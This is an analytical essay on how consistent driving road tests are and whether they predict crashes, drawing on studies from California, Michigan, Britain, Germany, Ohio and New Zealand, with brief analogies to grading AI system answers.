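Shumaker's California study separates the causes better because each driver drove two routes back to back and both examiners scored both drives. The two examiners' scores for the same drive correlated at 0.69 (interrater reliability). One examiner's scores for the same driver on the two routes correlated at 0.66 (interroute reliability). When both the examiner and the route differed, the scores correlated at 0.60 (net reliability).

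Two scores correlate because they share some influences. When both the examiner and the route change, the scores share only the driver, so their correlation of 0.60 is the driver's part of the variance. When two examiners watch the same drive, their scores also share whatever was special about that driver on that route. This raises the correlation to 0.69, so the driver-by-route part is 0.69 − 0.60, or 0.09. When the same examiner scores a driver on two routes, the correlation is 0.66, so the driver-by-examiner part is 0.66 − 0.60, or 0.06. The remaining 0.25 of the variance is specific to a single examiner's score of a single drive.

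| Part of the score | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Drives well on both routes, and both examiners see it | 0.60 |
| Driver by route | Does unusually badly on one route, and both examiners see it | 0.09 |
| Driver by examiner | Impresses one examiner more than the other on both routes | 0.06 |
| Remainder | One examiner misses a fault on one drive | 0.25 |

The Norwegian experiment shows a driver-by-route effect. Bjørnskau found that candidates from Oslo made relatively more errors on rural roads, while candidates from outside the cities made more in city traffic. A test mostly in town would rank these drivers differently from a test mostly in the country, even if the examiners made no mistakes.

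In California, examiners seem to have caused much more of the inconsistency than drivers did. The driver-by-examiner part and the remainder add up to 0.31, and 0.09 came from differences between one drive and the next that both examiners noticed. This is nearly the reverse of Baughan and Sexton's explanation for Britain.

Both results could still be right, because the tests counted different things. The average Californian driver in Shumaker's reliability analysis lost about 24 points, mostly for small errors. Drivers make many of these even on a short drive, so their totals shouldn't change much from one route to the next. British candidates failed on serious faults, which are rare, so the number varies a lot from drive to drive. Shumaker's analysis left out California's closest equivalent, the errors that got drivers disqualified.

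Shumaker's drivers also had no time to change between drives. Someone who was nervous or had slept badly would have done worse on both routes, and the calculation would count this as part of their driving ability. Both examiners had already formed an opinion of the driver before the second route. If a good first drive made them both more generous on the second, the calculation would count that as ability too. The 0.60 is therefore probably too high as a measure of lasting ability. On passes and fails alone, net reliability was 0.45, still well above the British 0.25 for tests taken days apart.

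The split is approximate because, with 284 drivers, each correlation could easily be off by 0.06 or more. We therefore can't say whether the route or the examiner mattered more to how particular drivers did. The figures also combine six offices whose average scores differed. If both examiners in one office were strict, their low scores would look like bad driving. But averaging the correlations from the separate offices gives 0.65, 0.67 and 0.56, which lead to a similar split: 0.56 for the driver, 0.09 for driver by route, 0.11 for driver by examiner and 0.24 for the remainder.

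### Another examiner or another drive

Splitting the variance allows us to predict how much a different kind of test would help. This method is called generalizability theory. It treats the examiner and the route as samples from all those that a driver might have had, and asks how well the score would hold up if both were different. When several scores are averaged, each source of error shrinks in proportion to how many times it was sampled:

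reliability = D / (D + DR / routes + DE / examiners + R / scores)

D is the driver's part, DR is driver by route, DE is driver by examiner, and R is the remainder. "Scores" means the total number of score sheets.

Having a second examiner score the same drive halves the driver-by-examiner part and the remainder but leaves the driver-by-route part unchanged. Reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.125), or 0.71. A second full test, with a new route and a new examiner, halves all three sources of error and gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.045 + 0.03 + 0.125), or 0.75.

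| Design | Score sheets | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner, one drive | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two examiners, same drive | 2 | 0.71 |
| One examiner, two drives | 2 | 0.72 |
| Two drives, each with its own examiner | 2 | 0.75 |
| Two examiners, both on two drives | 4 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited examiners, one drive | Unlimited | 0.87 |

Adding examiners helps a lot at first, because so much of the error in California came from them. But reliability levels off at 0.87, since even an infinite number of examiners would be watching one drive on one route. Five full tests would give a higher reliability.

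These predictions depend on strong assumptions. The sources of error must be additive and independent, so that one examiner's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Any prejudice that both examiners share is treated as a fact about the driver. The routes and examiners must also be typical, but each office contributed only two of each.

Because the predictions come from correlations, they also ignore differences in difficulty between routes. In Fullerton, drivers failed 24% of tests on one route and 54% on the other, mostly because examiners disqualified more drivers on the second. The choice of route could decide the result for a candidate near the pass mark. Generalizability theory can include such differences when the aim is to pass or fail people and not just to rank them, and reliability then falls.

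### Evidence from other retests

Other American studies, which Shumaker reviewed, also suggest that single tests are fairly unreliable. When Vanosdall and colleagues retested drivers in Michigan in 1977 with different raters, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.40 on the state's standard road test and 0.59 on a new one. The new test was a shorter version of the Driver Performance Measurement, which had a reported retest reliability of 0.89. But researchers got that figure by pooling two raters' scores over three routes and adjusting for the routes' different lengths. Averaging six independent scores, each with a reliability of 0.59, would give a reliability of about 0.90. The tests weren't identical, so the close match may be a coincidence, but pooling alone could explain most of the difference between 0.59 and 0.89.

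A ten-minute test in Oklahoma shows the effect of a small sample more directly. On the part that covered driving practices, two raters' scores correlated at 0.74, but scores from alternate routes correlated at only 0.48. The raters largely agreed about what they saw, but a driver's score on one short route was a poor guide to their score on another. If we split these scores as we did California's, the driver-by-route part is at least 0.26, and even unlimited raters on one route could not raise reliability above about 0.65. Scores for driving skills were much more consistent, correlating at 0.83 between raters and 0.76 between routes. An examiner therefore needs to see more driving to judge practices as reliably as skills.

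A 30-minute test from the University of Southern California had a high retest correlation, 0.80, for both new and experienced drivers, but it used two raters and the retest was on the same day.

Whether adding examiners is worthwhile could depend heavily on the time between tests. Suppose the correlation between Californian tests on different days, with different examiners and routes, was really 0.40, as on Michigan's standard test, and the other 0.20 of the driver's part was just how well they were driving that day. A second examiner on the same drive would raise reliability from 0.40 to only 0.47. A second test on another day would raise it to 0.57, almost the 0.58 that unlimited examiners could reach on the first drive.

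De Winter and Kovácsová conclude that assessing drivers reliably requires recording their driving over long periods, and suggest that monitoring devices in cars could do this. Licensing agencies could also make the existing test cover more. Baughan, Gregersen and colleagues, in *Towards European standards for Testing*, sent trained auditors to examine 3,150 road tests in six European countries. The tests rarely covered everything in the European licensing directives, and their content varied more between types of test centre than between countries. The researchers recommended at least 25 minutes on the road, with more time on motorways and outside towns.

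More raters can't make up for too small a sample of behavior. If ten experts score one answer from an AI system, their average may be a very good judgment of that answer, but developers can learn little from it about how the system would handle a different request. Similarly, adding examiners to a driving test can't show how the candidate drives on a motorway if there isn't one near the test centre.

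## How scoring rules affect examiners' consistency

Licensing agencies can also try to make a test more consistent by changing what examiners record. According to Shumaker, most American road tests resemble one that McGlade developed in 1963. The examiner watches for errors throughout the test and subtracts points for them from 100. California's old test, which Shumaker studied, worked this way.

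Other tests fix in advance where the examiner will look. Michigan's Driver Performance Measurement, from 1975, had raters score drivers' search, direction and speed control at set places. ADOPT, the ten-minute Oklahoma test, did the same for 51 behaviors. California adopted the idea for its new test, the Driving Performance Evaluation (DPE). *An Evaluation of a New Driver Licensing Road Test* (Hagge, 1994) compared the DPE with the old test. On the old test, a driver could make any number of errors, and examiners learned to look for them all the time. The DPE has a fixed number of possible errors, and examiners learn to watch for particular maneuvers at particular places.

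### One lane change on two score sheets

Suppose a driver changes lanes eight times during a test and forgets to check the blind spot twice. On California's old test, the examiner marks each error they notice.

On the DPE, the examiner scores only two lane changes, one to the left and one to the right, at places on the route that the office chose beforehand. Just before each one, the examiner circles a letter at the top of a column on the score sheet. Below it are five items: traffic check, signal, speed, spacing and steering control. The written criteria for a traffic check include looking ahead, to the side and to the rear, using the mirrors and checking the blind spot. If the driver fails any of these, the examiner strikes out the item and the driver loses one point, whether they looked nowhere or forgot only the blind spot. The other six lane changes don't count unless the driver does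 something that would disqualify them anywhere on the route.

The DPE should help two examiners agree, because both watch the driver's head at the same moment. But it also ignores much of what the driver does. Suppose examiners on the old test notice each missed check half the time. Two of them would then record the same number of missed checks for this driver only 38% of the time, but each would have a 75% chance of catching at least one. Now suppose examiners on the DPE never miss anything at the set places, so they always agree. If the driver's two lapses happen at random, there is a 54% chance that both fall among the six lane changes that don't count, in which case both examiners give the driver a perfect score for lane changes. Each examiner's chance of detecting the bad habit is therefore 46%, down from 75% on the old test.

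Set places also make it easier to practise for the test. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), the National Academies' review of American and foreign road tests, points out that instructors can teach to a fixed route instead of general competence. Britain no longer tells instructors the routes, but they learn them anyway. California keeps the DPE's score sheet and routes secret for security reasons.

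### Michigan's figures and the Spearman-Brown formula

The Michigan test seems to show that fixed observation points work extremely well. According to Shumaker, its interrater reliability was above 0.90, and its retest reliability was 0.89 for the overall score and 0.96 for scores on particular behaviors. But these figures are inflated because, as we saw, the researchers pooled two raters' scores over three routes. To adjust for the routes' different lengths, they used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

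new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one route gives a reliability of 0.60, three similar routes should give (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or 0.82. This calculation is valid if the added routes are as good as the first and the errors are independent. But the 0.82 is the reliability of the three-route test, so a licensing office that uses one examiner on one route won't get it.

California's old test, which had no fixed observation points, would have looked almost as reliable as Michigan's if its scores had also been averaged over two examiners and three routes. Using the earlier split of its scores, we get 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.09/3 + 0.06/2 + 0.25/6), or 0.86, compared with Michigan's 0.89.

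If Michigan's raters correlated at 0.90 on scores pooled over three routes, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.75 on one route. In 1979, Engel and colleagues reported 0.74 for a variant of the Michigan test in which examiners scored 41 behaviors along the entire route. So Michigan's figures give us little reason to think that scoring at set places made raters more consistent.

ADOPT is better evidence because its raters' total scores correlated at 0.84 after only ten minutes of driving, so the length of the test can't easily explain their agreement. But as we saw, a driver's score for driving practices on one route did not predict their score on another well.

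### California's redesign

The DPE's first results were disappointing because fixed observation points had not produced any obvious improvement in consistency. *Pilot of the Driving Performance Evaluation* (Hagge, 1993) reported on two weeks of tests at four offices in August 1993, with one examiner in the front seat and another in the back. Their scores correlated at 0.68, about the same as the 0.69 for California's road test in 1978. With only 142 score sheets, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.76, and the range is wider if the sheets came in pairs from 71 drives.

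The department then revised the scoring criteria and procedures. For the next trial, it used the same six offices as Shumaker's study and, where possible, the same examiners. The examiners had a week of training and three days of practice scoring in pairs. Between December 1993 and February 1994, they tested 480 new drivers, swapping seats after each test.

| | Old test | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
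| Interrater reliability | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Interroute reliability | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Net reliability | 0.60 | 0.78 |

All the figures exclude drivers whom the front-seat examiner disqualified. The first row is a fair comparison, since in both studies two examiners scored the same drive. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.81 is unlikely to be due to chance. But some pairs of examiners were still much more consistent than others. Fullerton's pair had the lowest correlation and Westminster's the highest on both tests, and the gap between them hardly changed, going from 0.28 to 0.26.

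The other two rows are less comparable. Shumaker's drivers completed two separate routes, while Hagge's completed only one, so Hagge divided the score sheet into two matching halves, the odd-numbered and even-numbered maneuvers. One examiner's scores on the two halves correlated at 0.71. Scores from two different examiners, one for each half, correlated at 0.64. Hagge used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the correlations between two full-length tests, which raised 0.71 to 0.83 and 0.64 to 0.78.

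For net reliability, this adjustment goes too far. It assumes that a longer test shrinks every kind of error, but if an examiner happens to be harsh on a particular driver, another twenty minutes with the same examiner won't help. We can allow for this by splitting the half-test scores as we split Shumaker's. Examiners' scores for the same half correlated at 0.76, so the driver's part is 0.64, driver by route is 0.12, driver by examiner is 0.07 and the remainder is 0.17. Doubling the test halves only the driver-by-route part and the remainder:

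0.64 / (0.64 + 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.085) = 0.75

The same method predicts an interrater reliability of 0.82 for the full test, close to the 0.81 Hagge observed. The plain Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.86. So 0.75 is probably a better estimate of the new test's net reliability than 0.78.

Examiners also agreed much more about who passed. Their results correlated at 0.84, up from 0.55 on the old test, but only the new figure includes drivers whom an examiner disqualified. Shumaker had suspected that leaving them out made agreement look too low, and the 0.84 seems to support this. However, only the front-seat examiner could end a test early. When that happened, the examiner in the back would almost certainly have noticed, and had an unfinished score sheet and a strong hint that the driver should fail. In Fullerton, where examiners disqualified 40% of new drivers, results correlated at 0.89 and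 scores at only 0.68.

### The rubric, the length and the training

California changed the rubric, the length of the test and the examiners' training all at once, so the trial can't tell us directly which of them made the difference. But we can estimate the effect of length, because we know how the old test's scores split up. If the old test had been twice as long, with the same rubric and the same examiners, its driver-by-route part and remainder would have halved:

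| | Old test | Old test at double length (predicted) | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrater reliability | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Interroute reliability | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Net reliability | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 (recalculated) |

By this estimate, length alone accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in interrater reliability, and the new rubric and training together account for the rest.

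The new test may not have been twice as long, though. Hagge put the old one at 10 to 15 minutes and described the DPE as 5 to 10 minutes longer. But the version in the trial had extra maneuvers so that it could be split into halves, and a completed test took 37 minutes on average, including the vehicle check and the examiner's closing comments. If the drive was only 50% longer than the old one, the predicted interrater reliability is 0.74, and the added length explains a little under half of the improvement.

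An older California experiment produced similar figures. In 1978, Ratz lengthened the department's usual test, and interrater reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.75. It reached 0.78 in a version that also included parallel parking. When Hagge rescored the new test without most of the extra maneuvers, interrater reliability fell from 0.81 to 0.77.

The rubric and the training together account for the remaining improvement, which is modest. The August pilot suggests that the rubric can't improve consistency much without well-written criteria and examiners who know how to use them. Rudisill's highly consistent raters in Michigan had 26 hours of training, and California's examiners had a week. The rubric may also help the training work, because it is much easier to teach people to watch for a shoulder check at a certain junction than to teach them to notice everything.

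### Which behaviors examiners agree about

Hagge also calculated how well examiners agreed on each item on the score sheet. Correlations between examiners were 0.61 to 0.80 for traffic checks during lane changes, but only 0.08 and 0.27 for traffic checks while driving straight through a business district. Drivers made these errors about equally often (10% to 22% of the time for lane changes and 19% for the straight sections), so the gap isn't due to one error being much rarer.

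This is probably because a lane change has a definite moment when the driver must look, while on a straight road the driver should be looking all the time and the examiner has to decide how much looking is enough. The revised guide tells examiners to infer whether a driver is searching 10 to 15 seconds ahead partly from changes in speed and lane position. Choosing a stretch of road in advance doesn't help much if examiners must still make a vague judgment there. According to the guide itself, no criteria could be explicit enough to make examiners agree about every behavior.

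Examiners also still used their discretion when scoring with the rubric. Drivers could make up to 20 errors and pass. Among those who completed the test, 21 drivers made 19 errors and 18 made 20, but only five made 21. Hagge suggests that examiners may have tended to pass people who had narrowly failed. An examiner who is keeping count knows when one more error will fail the driver, and may then judge a doubtful shoulder check more generously.

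Most of the fails also had little to do with the fixed observation points. In the trial, 48% of new drivers failed. Nearly three-quarters of those fails, or 35% of all new drivers, were disqualifications for errors that examiners could mark anywhere, as in the old test.

### Germany's mixture of counting and judging

Germany's redesigned driving test gives examiners more freedom. In *Optimisation of the Practical Driving Test*, the 2008 report that laid the groundwork for the redesign, Sturzbecher, Bönninger and Rüdel describe the examiner's work as a cycle of planning what to observe, observing it, assessing it, checking whether there is a good enough basis for a decision, and deciding. They accept that this requires balancing standard demands, which make tests comparable, with the discretion examiners need to adapt the test to the candidate.

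*Optimisation of the practical driving test* (Sturzbecher, Mörl and Kaltenbaek, 2015) sets out a model that combines marks for single events with an overall judgment of competence. The version that went to trial has eight driving tasks, such as changing lanes, crossing junctions and using roundabouts. It also has five areas of competence that matter in every task: observing traffic, positioning the car, adapting speed, communicating with other road users, and handling the car in an environmentally friendly way.

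During the drive, the examiner uses a tablet to record notable events as slight errors, serious errors or unusually good performance. How serious an error is depends on how dangerous the behavior could be. A slightly hesitant lane change is normal for a beginner and doesn't count as an error. If the driver forgets to check the blind spot, the examiner records an error under both lane changes and traffic observation. Afterwards, the examiner rates each task and each area of competence as very good, good, sufficient or unsatisfactory, and bases the result on these ratings. Some errors, such as grossly ignoring another driver's right of way, mean an immediate fail.

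The trial by Sturzbecher and colleagues covered more than 9,500 tests in four regions. Researchers compared pairs of examiners in 55 tests in real traffic, and the pairs agreed on the result every time. They also agreed satisfactorily about the ratings and slight errors in the 35 tests for an ordinary car licence, but not in the other 20, which were for various types of licence. In 30 of 260 ratings, one examiner rated a task or area of competence that the other said had never come up. The researchers left these cases out of their calculations and acknowledge that this probably made the agreement look better than it was. They blame the disagreements on constant switching between types of vehicle and a lack of practice.

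The filmed drives provide some evidence about how practice affects consistency. Examiners first scored the three films after one day of training, and their agreement on who should pass was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.48 by the middle of the trial and 0.74 by the end, after months of using the new system at work. The rubric was the same throughout, so experience seems to have had a large effect. But the films were also the same, and, as the researchers mention, examiners may have known by the third viewing where the difficult moments were. It would have been better to show some new films at the end.

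### Counting faults and judging competence

People who write rubrics for AI answers have to make a similar choice between counting errors and judging the whole. In driving tests, that choice can change who passes. One driver might forget to check the blind spot three times, while another forgets once, signals late once and stops too far from the line once. Both have made three errors, but the first has a habit that could easily cause a crash, while the second has had three unrelated lapses. An examiner who judges competence can give the first driver a poor rating for traffic observation, but one who only counts errors has to treat both drivers the same.

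A driver's score also depends on how errors are counted. According to the National Academies, 24 American states publish how they score the driving test. Of these, 18 count penalties and six give points for what the driver does correctly. California and four other states add penalty points every time a driver repeats an error, but Washington counts the same error only once. Under Washington's rule, if each type of error carries the same penalty, a driver who keeps forgetting to check the blind spot would get a better score than one who makes three unrelated errors.

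Counting errors can also penalise drivers for things that don't matter much. Hagge had examiners test 38 experienced volunteers with no crashes or traffic tickets in the past three years. They did far better than the new drivers overall, and only 5% of them failed. But when stopping at intersections, those who completed the test averaged 1.00 errors in how far they stopped from the line or the car in front, compared with 0.53 for the new drivers. Hagge had expected some results like this, because experienced drivers pick up bad habits. Those habits may not lead to crashes, and California put off studying how the new test relates to crash records until a later pilot.

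The main argument for counting errors is that people can check the count. A driver who fails with 21 errors can see on the score sheet where the errors were, and a supervisor can compare two examiners' sheets item by item. Ratings are harder to check, because if one examiner rates a driver's traffic observation as sufficient and another as unsatisfactory, they may have seen the same events and weighed them differently. German examiners, as we saw, agreed poorly when they rated tasks from film. Germany's system makes ratings easier to check by recording events alongside them, but a supervisor can't tell from the record whether the examiner weighed the events sensibly.

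The National Academies found no detailed information on whether scoring faults or scoring competence is more effective. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of examiners the same amount of training and showing them the same drives, with one group counting faults and the other judging competence. California and Germany each tested a new rubric as part of a larger package of changes, so neither trial allowed that comparison.

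## Whether road-test results predict crashes

California's redesign made examiners more consistent, but consistent examiners may still measure something that has little to do with safety. One way to check is to test groups that should differ in how safely they drive. If experienced drivers with clean records failed as often as beginners, something would be wrong with the test.

Romanowicz and Hagge made this comparison in three offices between September 1994 and February 1995:

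| Group | Drivers | Failed | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers | 2,350 | 52.6% | 9.9 |
| New to California, licensed in another state | 206 | 31.6% | 8.3 |
| Renewals with good records | 343 | 14.9% | 7.5 |
| Renewals with a written test | 449 | 24.1% | 8.3 |
| Three or more accidents in a year | 29 | 31.0% | 12.1 |
| Limited-term renewals | 128 | 48.4% | 10.4 |

Drivers in the limited-term group had worsening physical or mental conditions that affected their driving. The average errors exclude drivers whom an examiner disqualified.

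The fail rates are in a sensible order, and beginners failed three and a half times as often as renewing drivers with good records. But the examiners had to write each driver's group on the score sheet, so they knew when they were testing a beginner and may have looked harder for mistakes. The renewing drivers also had less reason to be nervous, because staff would tell any who asked that the result wouldn't decide whether they kept their licence.

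This would be weak evidence even if the examiners hadn't known. Beginners differ from experienced drivers in many ways, and only some of those differences cause crashes. A test of how smoothly people change gear would probably separate the two groups very well but might be useless for predicting which beginners will crash.

Romanowicz and Hagge therefore also looked up the accident records of the renewing drivers and of those with three accidents in a year. Of the 42 who had been in two or more accidents in the past three years, 26.2% failed, compared with 19.7% of the 654 who had been in none. Adjusting for age, sex and examiner widened the gap to 28.2% against 19.6%, but with only 42 drivers in one group, it still wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted gap runs from about −7 to 20 percentage points, so drivers with accidents might fail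 twice as often as the others, or less often than them.

The comparison also uses past crashes, while a licensing agency wants to predict future ones. Someone who has crashed twice may have become more careful since.

### Following new drivers after the test

Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 British drivers with questionnaires the drivers filled in about seven months after passing. The number of driving faults on the test was unrelated to whether men reported an accident in their first six months, and weakly related for women.

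But people who had made more faults also drove less, were less likely to drive in the dark, and were slightly older. Baughan and Sexton adjusted for this with the model

accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂ / age + b₃ × drives in the dark + b₄ × driving faults)

where b₄ measures how expected accidents change with each extra fault, among people of the same age who drive the same distance and drive in the dark equally often. It was positive and statistically significant. Some invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose drivers with few faults average 4,000 miles and drivers with many faults average 3,000, and that in each group 100 drivers have 16 accidents between them. The accident rate per driver is the same, but the drivers with many faults have a third more accidents per mile.

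The fault count hardly predicts who will have the most accidents as things stand. Baughan and Sexton argue that there is still a case for failing people with many faults, because licensing them relies on their continuing to drive less than others. Nobody understands why they drive less, and they could start driving more at any time, for instance by taking a job with a night-time commute. However, Baughan and Sexton admit that miles driven measure practice as well as exposure to danger, so people who start driving more may also get better at it.

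This study couldn't test most of what examiners decide, because everyone in it had passed and so had made no serious faults. It only compared people who passed well with people who barely passed.

Researchers can partly get around this because most people who fail pass later, so they can count how many times each new driver failed first. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, did this for nearly everyone under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018, using police-reported crashes. Their crash records covered two months for 129,717 drivers and a full year for 123,294. Each failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months (95% confidence interval 4% to 18%) and 8% more in the first year (5% to 12%). Ohio's new drivers averaged 143 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, so one more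 failure corresponded to about 11 more crashes per 1,000.

Drivers' error scores on the test they finally passed also predicted crashes to some extent. Each additional error point was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months. The scores had a standard deviation of about eight points, so a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse had roughly 8% more crashes. The 8% is approximate because the 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

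Walshe and colleagues adjusted for age, for how long people had held a learner's permit, and for the income and education of their neighbourhood. The neighbourhood adjustment matters because people in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods failed their first test more often than people in the richest tenth (38.5% against 25.4%) and had more crashes in their first year (176 per 1,000 drivers against 98). But the researchers had no data on mileage. If people who failed more often also drove less, as in Britain, these figures would understate their risk per mile.

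The link looks stronger in New South Wales. Boufous and colleagues (2011), in *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24. Those who failed the road test at least four times were 1.79 times as likely to crash as those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65), after adjusting for their backgrounds, behavior and how they learned to drive.

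This is consistent with the Ohio finding. If each failure raises the crash rate by 8%, four failures raise it by 36%, which is well within the Australian confidence interval. Four failures are also much more informative about a driver than one. In the earlier example that fitted the British retest results, half the candidates had a 64% chance of passing any given test and the other half had a 16% chance. The weaker half makes up 70% of those who fail once and 97% of those who fail four times in a row without improving.

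However, few people fail four times. The National Academies report that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts. If at most 3% of new drivers fail four times, and they are 1.79 times as likely to crash, keeping all of them off the road would remove at most about 5% of the drivers who crash.

### Older drivers

Some places also test people who have driven for decades. New Zealand once required drivers aged 80 and over to take a road test every two years. *Prospective study of healthy older drivers* (Hoggarth, Innes and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that Keall and Frith did during that period. Keall and Frith followed 39,300 of these drivers for two years and counted crashes in which someone was hurt or killed.

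| First test | Crashed | Didn't crash | Total | Share who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 80 | 6,863 | 6,943 | 1.2% |
| Passed | 222 | 32,135 | 32,357 | 0.7% |

The risk of a crash rose by 33% each time a driver had to repeat the test, which is good evidence that the test measured something relevant to safety. But nearly three-quarters of the drivers who crashed had passed the first time, and almost 99% of the drivers who failed didn't have a serious crash.

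Hoggarth and colleagues calculate that New Zealand would have had to take nearly 100 of the drivers who failed off the road to prevent one serious crash. Even this overstates the test's value, because banning drivers who passed would also have prevented some crashes. Banning 87 people who had failed would have prevented about one crash, compared with about 0.6 for 87 people who had passed. Giving up driving also leaves older people with more depression and less social contact.

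The group of drivers who failed in this study included only people who eventually passed. About 5% of those tested never passed and lost their licences, so nobody could count the crashes they would have had. Others may have given up driving after getting the letter about the test. These people may have been the most dangerous drivers.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to let people who fail keep driving, which is ethically difficult. Two small studies did this with volunteers. In Australia, Anstey and colleagues gave 266 older drivers a road test and asked them about crashes every month for a year. Those who had scored in the fail range reported no more crashes than the others. In New Zealand, Hoggarth and colleagues followed 56 healthy drivers aged 70 to 84 for two years. Two of the 15 who had failed reported a crash, as did four of the 41 who had passed. The odds of a crash were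 1.42 times as high for those who had failed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 8.71, which is too wide to tell whether drivers who fail are more or less likely to crash.

Hoggarth and colleagues conclude that road tests are poor predictors of which healthy older drivers will crash. They may be right for practical purposes, but the two small studies are weak evidence that there is no link. The Australian study lasted only a year, and the New Zealand study, in which just six drivers crashed, could easily have missed an increase in risk as large as the one Keall and Frith found.

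### Score sheets and phone data in Washington

Crashes are so rare that some researchers count risky driving instead. Researchers in Washington State did this for *Predicting High-Risk Drivers*, the National Academies report on road tests. They had teenage learners install a phone app that recorded speeding, phone use, and hard braking, acceleration and cornering. An algorithm sorted the drivers into four groups, from low to high risk.

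The researchers also had detailed road-test score sheets for 312 of these learners. They trained a model to predict a driver's risk group from 122 items, 120 from the state's usual test and two they had added. The model was a series of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers used 248 drivers to train it and the most recent 64 to test it.

The model put 94.0% of the first 248 drivers in the right group but only 35.9% of the other 64. With so many items and so few drivers, a flexible model can find combinations of errors that fit particular people mostly by coincidence, so they don't help classify other drivers.

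The model classified 23 of the 64 drivers correctly (35.9%), fewer than the 25 (39%) that someone would have got right by ignoring the score sheets and guessing "low risk" every time. That guess wouldn't have required hindsight, because low risk was also the largest group among the first 248 drivers. The National Academies describe 35.9% as slightly better than the 25% expected by chance and conclude that the model has some predictive value, but 25% is the wrong comparison because the groups weren't equally large. The confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 24% to 48%, so the score sheets might still have some predictive value, but this result gives no evidence of it. Only two of the 64 drivers were high-risk, too few to show whether the model could identify the drivers a licensing agency most wants to find.

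The timing may also be a problem. The phone data ended on 3 March 2025, but the last 64 drivers took their tests on or after 15 April. If the researchers used no later data, they were comparing these drivers' tests with how they had driven before the test, while still learning.

The researchers also grouped related test items into 12 factors and found that two were associated with higher risk. One combined poor lane control with entering intersections too fast, and each one-unit increase in it was associated with 29% higher odds of being in a higher-risk group. The other combined hitting the curb, failing to parallel park in two attempts and forgetting the parking brake on a hill, and the corresponding figure was 33%. But if the 12 factors were independent and had no real effect, there would still be a 12% chance of at least two significant results. The researchers also built the factors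 from the 82 items that their model had already selected as useful, which makes chance findings more likely. The parking result is especially doubtful because Romanowicz and Hagge found that California's test separated beginners from good drivers slightly better without street parking.

### Why a real link can look weak

Even a good road test can correlate only weakly with crashes in studies like these, partly because crashes are rare. In the New Zealand table, drivers who failed first time were 1.7 times as likely to crash as those who passed, but the correlation between failing and crashing is only 0.02. If all 302 crashes had happened to drivers who failed, the correlation would still have been only 0.19, because thousands of drivers who failed would not have crashed.

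Unreliable measurement makes correlations smaller too. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Scores on California's old road test had a reliability of 0.60 when both the examiner and the route changed. The reliability of crash records, meaning how well they reflect drivers' real risk, is much lower.

Ohio's new drivers averaged 0.143 crashes in their first year. Suppose their real risks varied a good deal, with a standard deviation half as large as the average. The variance in real risk would then be about 0.005. But each driver's actual number of crashes also depends on luck, and for rare random events the variance due to luck equals the average, 0.143. The reliability of one year's crash record is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.143), or about 0.034. If skill on the test and real crash risk had a true correlation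 of 0.5, researchers would observe

0.5 × √(0.60 × 0.034) = 0.07

Most people would take 0.07 to mean that the test is worthless.

Crash records have other faults. Hoggarth and colleagues cite one study of older drivers in which the crashes people reported correlated at only 0.11 with official records, and another in which the two sources agreed with a kappa of 0.45. The drivers in their own study reported six crashes in two years, while the official records contained none. Some experts the National Academies consulted also doubted that crashes are the right standard, since a dangerous driver can go years without one and even the safest driver can't avoid them all.

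When we use the formula in reverse to estimate the test's real predictive value, we can fairly correct for luck in who crashes, because that luck isn't a flaw in the test. We shouldn't also correct for the test's own unreliability, because a licensing agency has to decide on the score that the examiner actually gave, not on the driver's average over many tests. Correcting only for the crash records lowers the estimate in this example from 0.5 to 0.5 × √0.60, or 0.39. If the score's reliability were only 0.25, about as low as kappa in the British retest, the estimate would be 0.25.

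Studies of people who passed also miss the widest differences between drivers. If a score correlates with risk at *r* among all candidates, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among those who remain is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If only the better half of candidates pass, and scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.60. A correlation of 0.39 then falls to about 0.25. Most candidates who fail do eventually drive, and about 95% of Ohio's applicants got a licence. But those who failed at first have usually had more practice by the time they are licensed, so their crash records can't show how they would have driven if they had been licensed after their first test.

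Weak correlations therefore don't show whether a test is good or bad, because both good and worthless tests can have them. Relative risks are more informative, because luck in who crashes largely averages out over thousands of drivers. In the large studies, drivers who did worse on the test had more crashes, but usually only slightly more. In Ohio, people who got their licence at 16 had 27% fewer crashes in their first two months than people who got it at 18, even after Walshe and colleagues adjusted for failed tests and test scores. A driver's age therefore predicted crashes better than whether they had failed once.

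### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

A road test may also predict crashes poorly because it measures whether people can drive safely, while crashes also depend on whether they choose to when alone. Few candidates will speed or pick up their phone with an examiner beside them. But the app in Washington recorded an average of 114 phone-use events per 100 miles, far more than any other kind of risky behavior.

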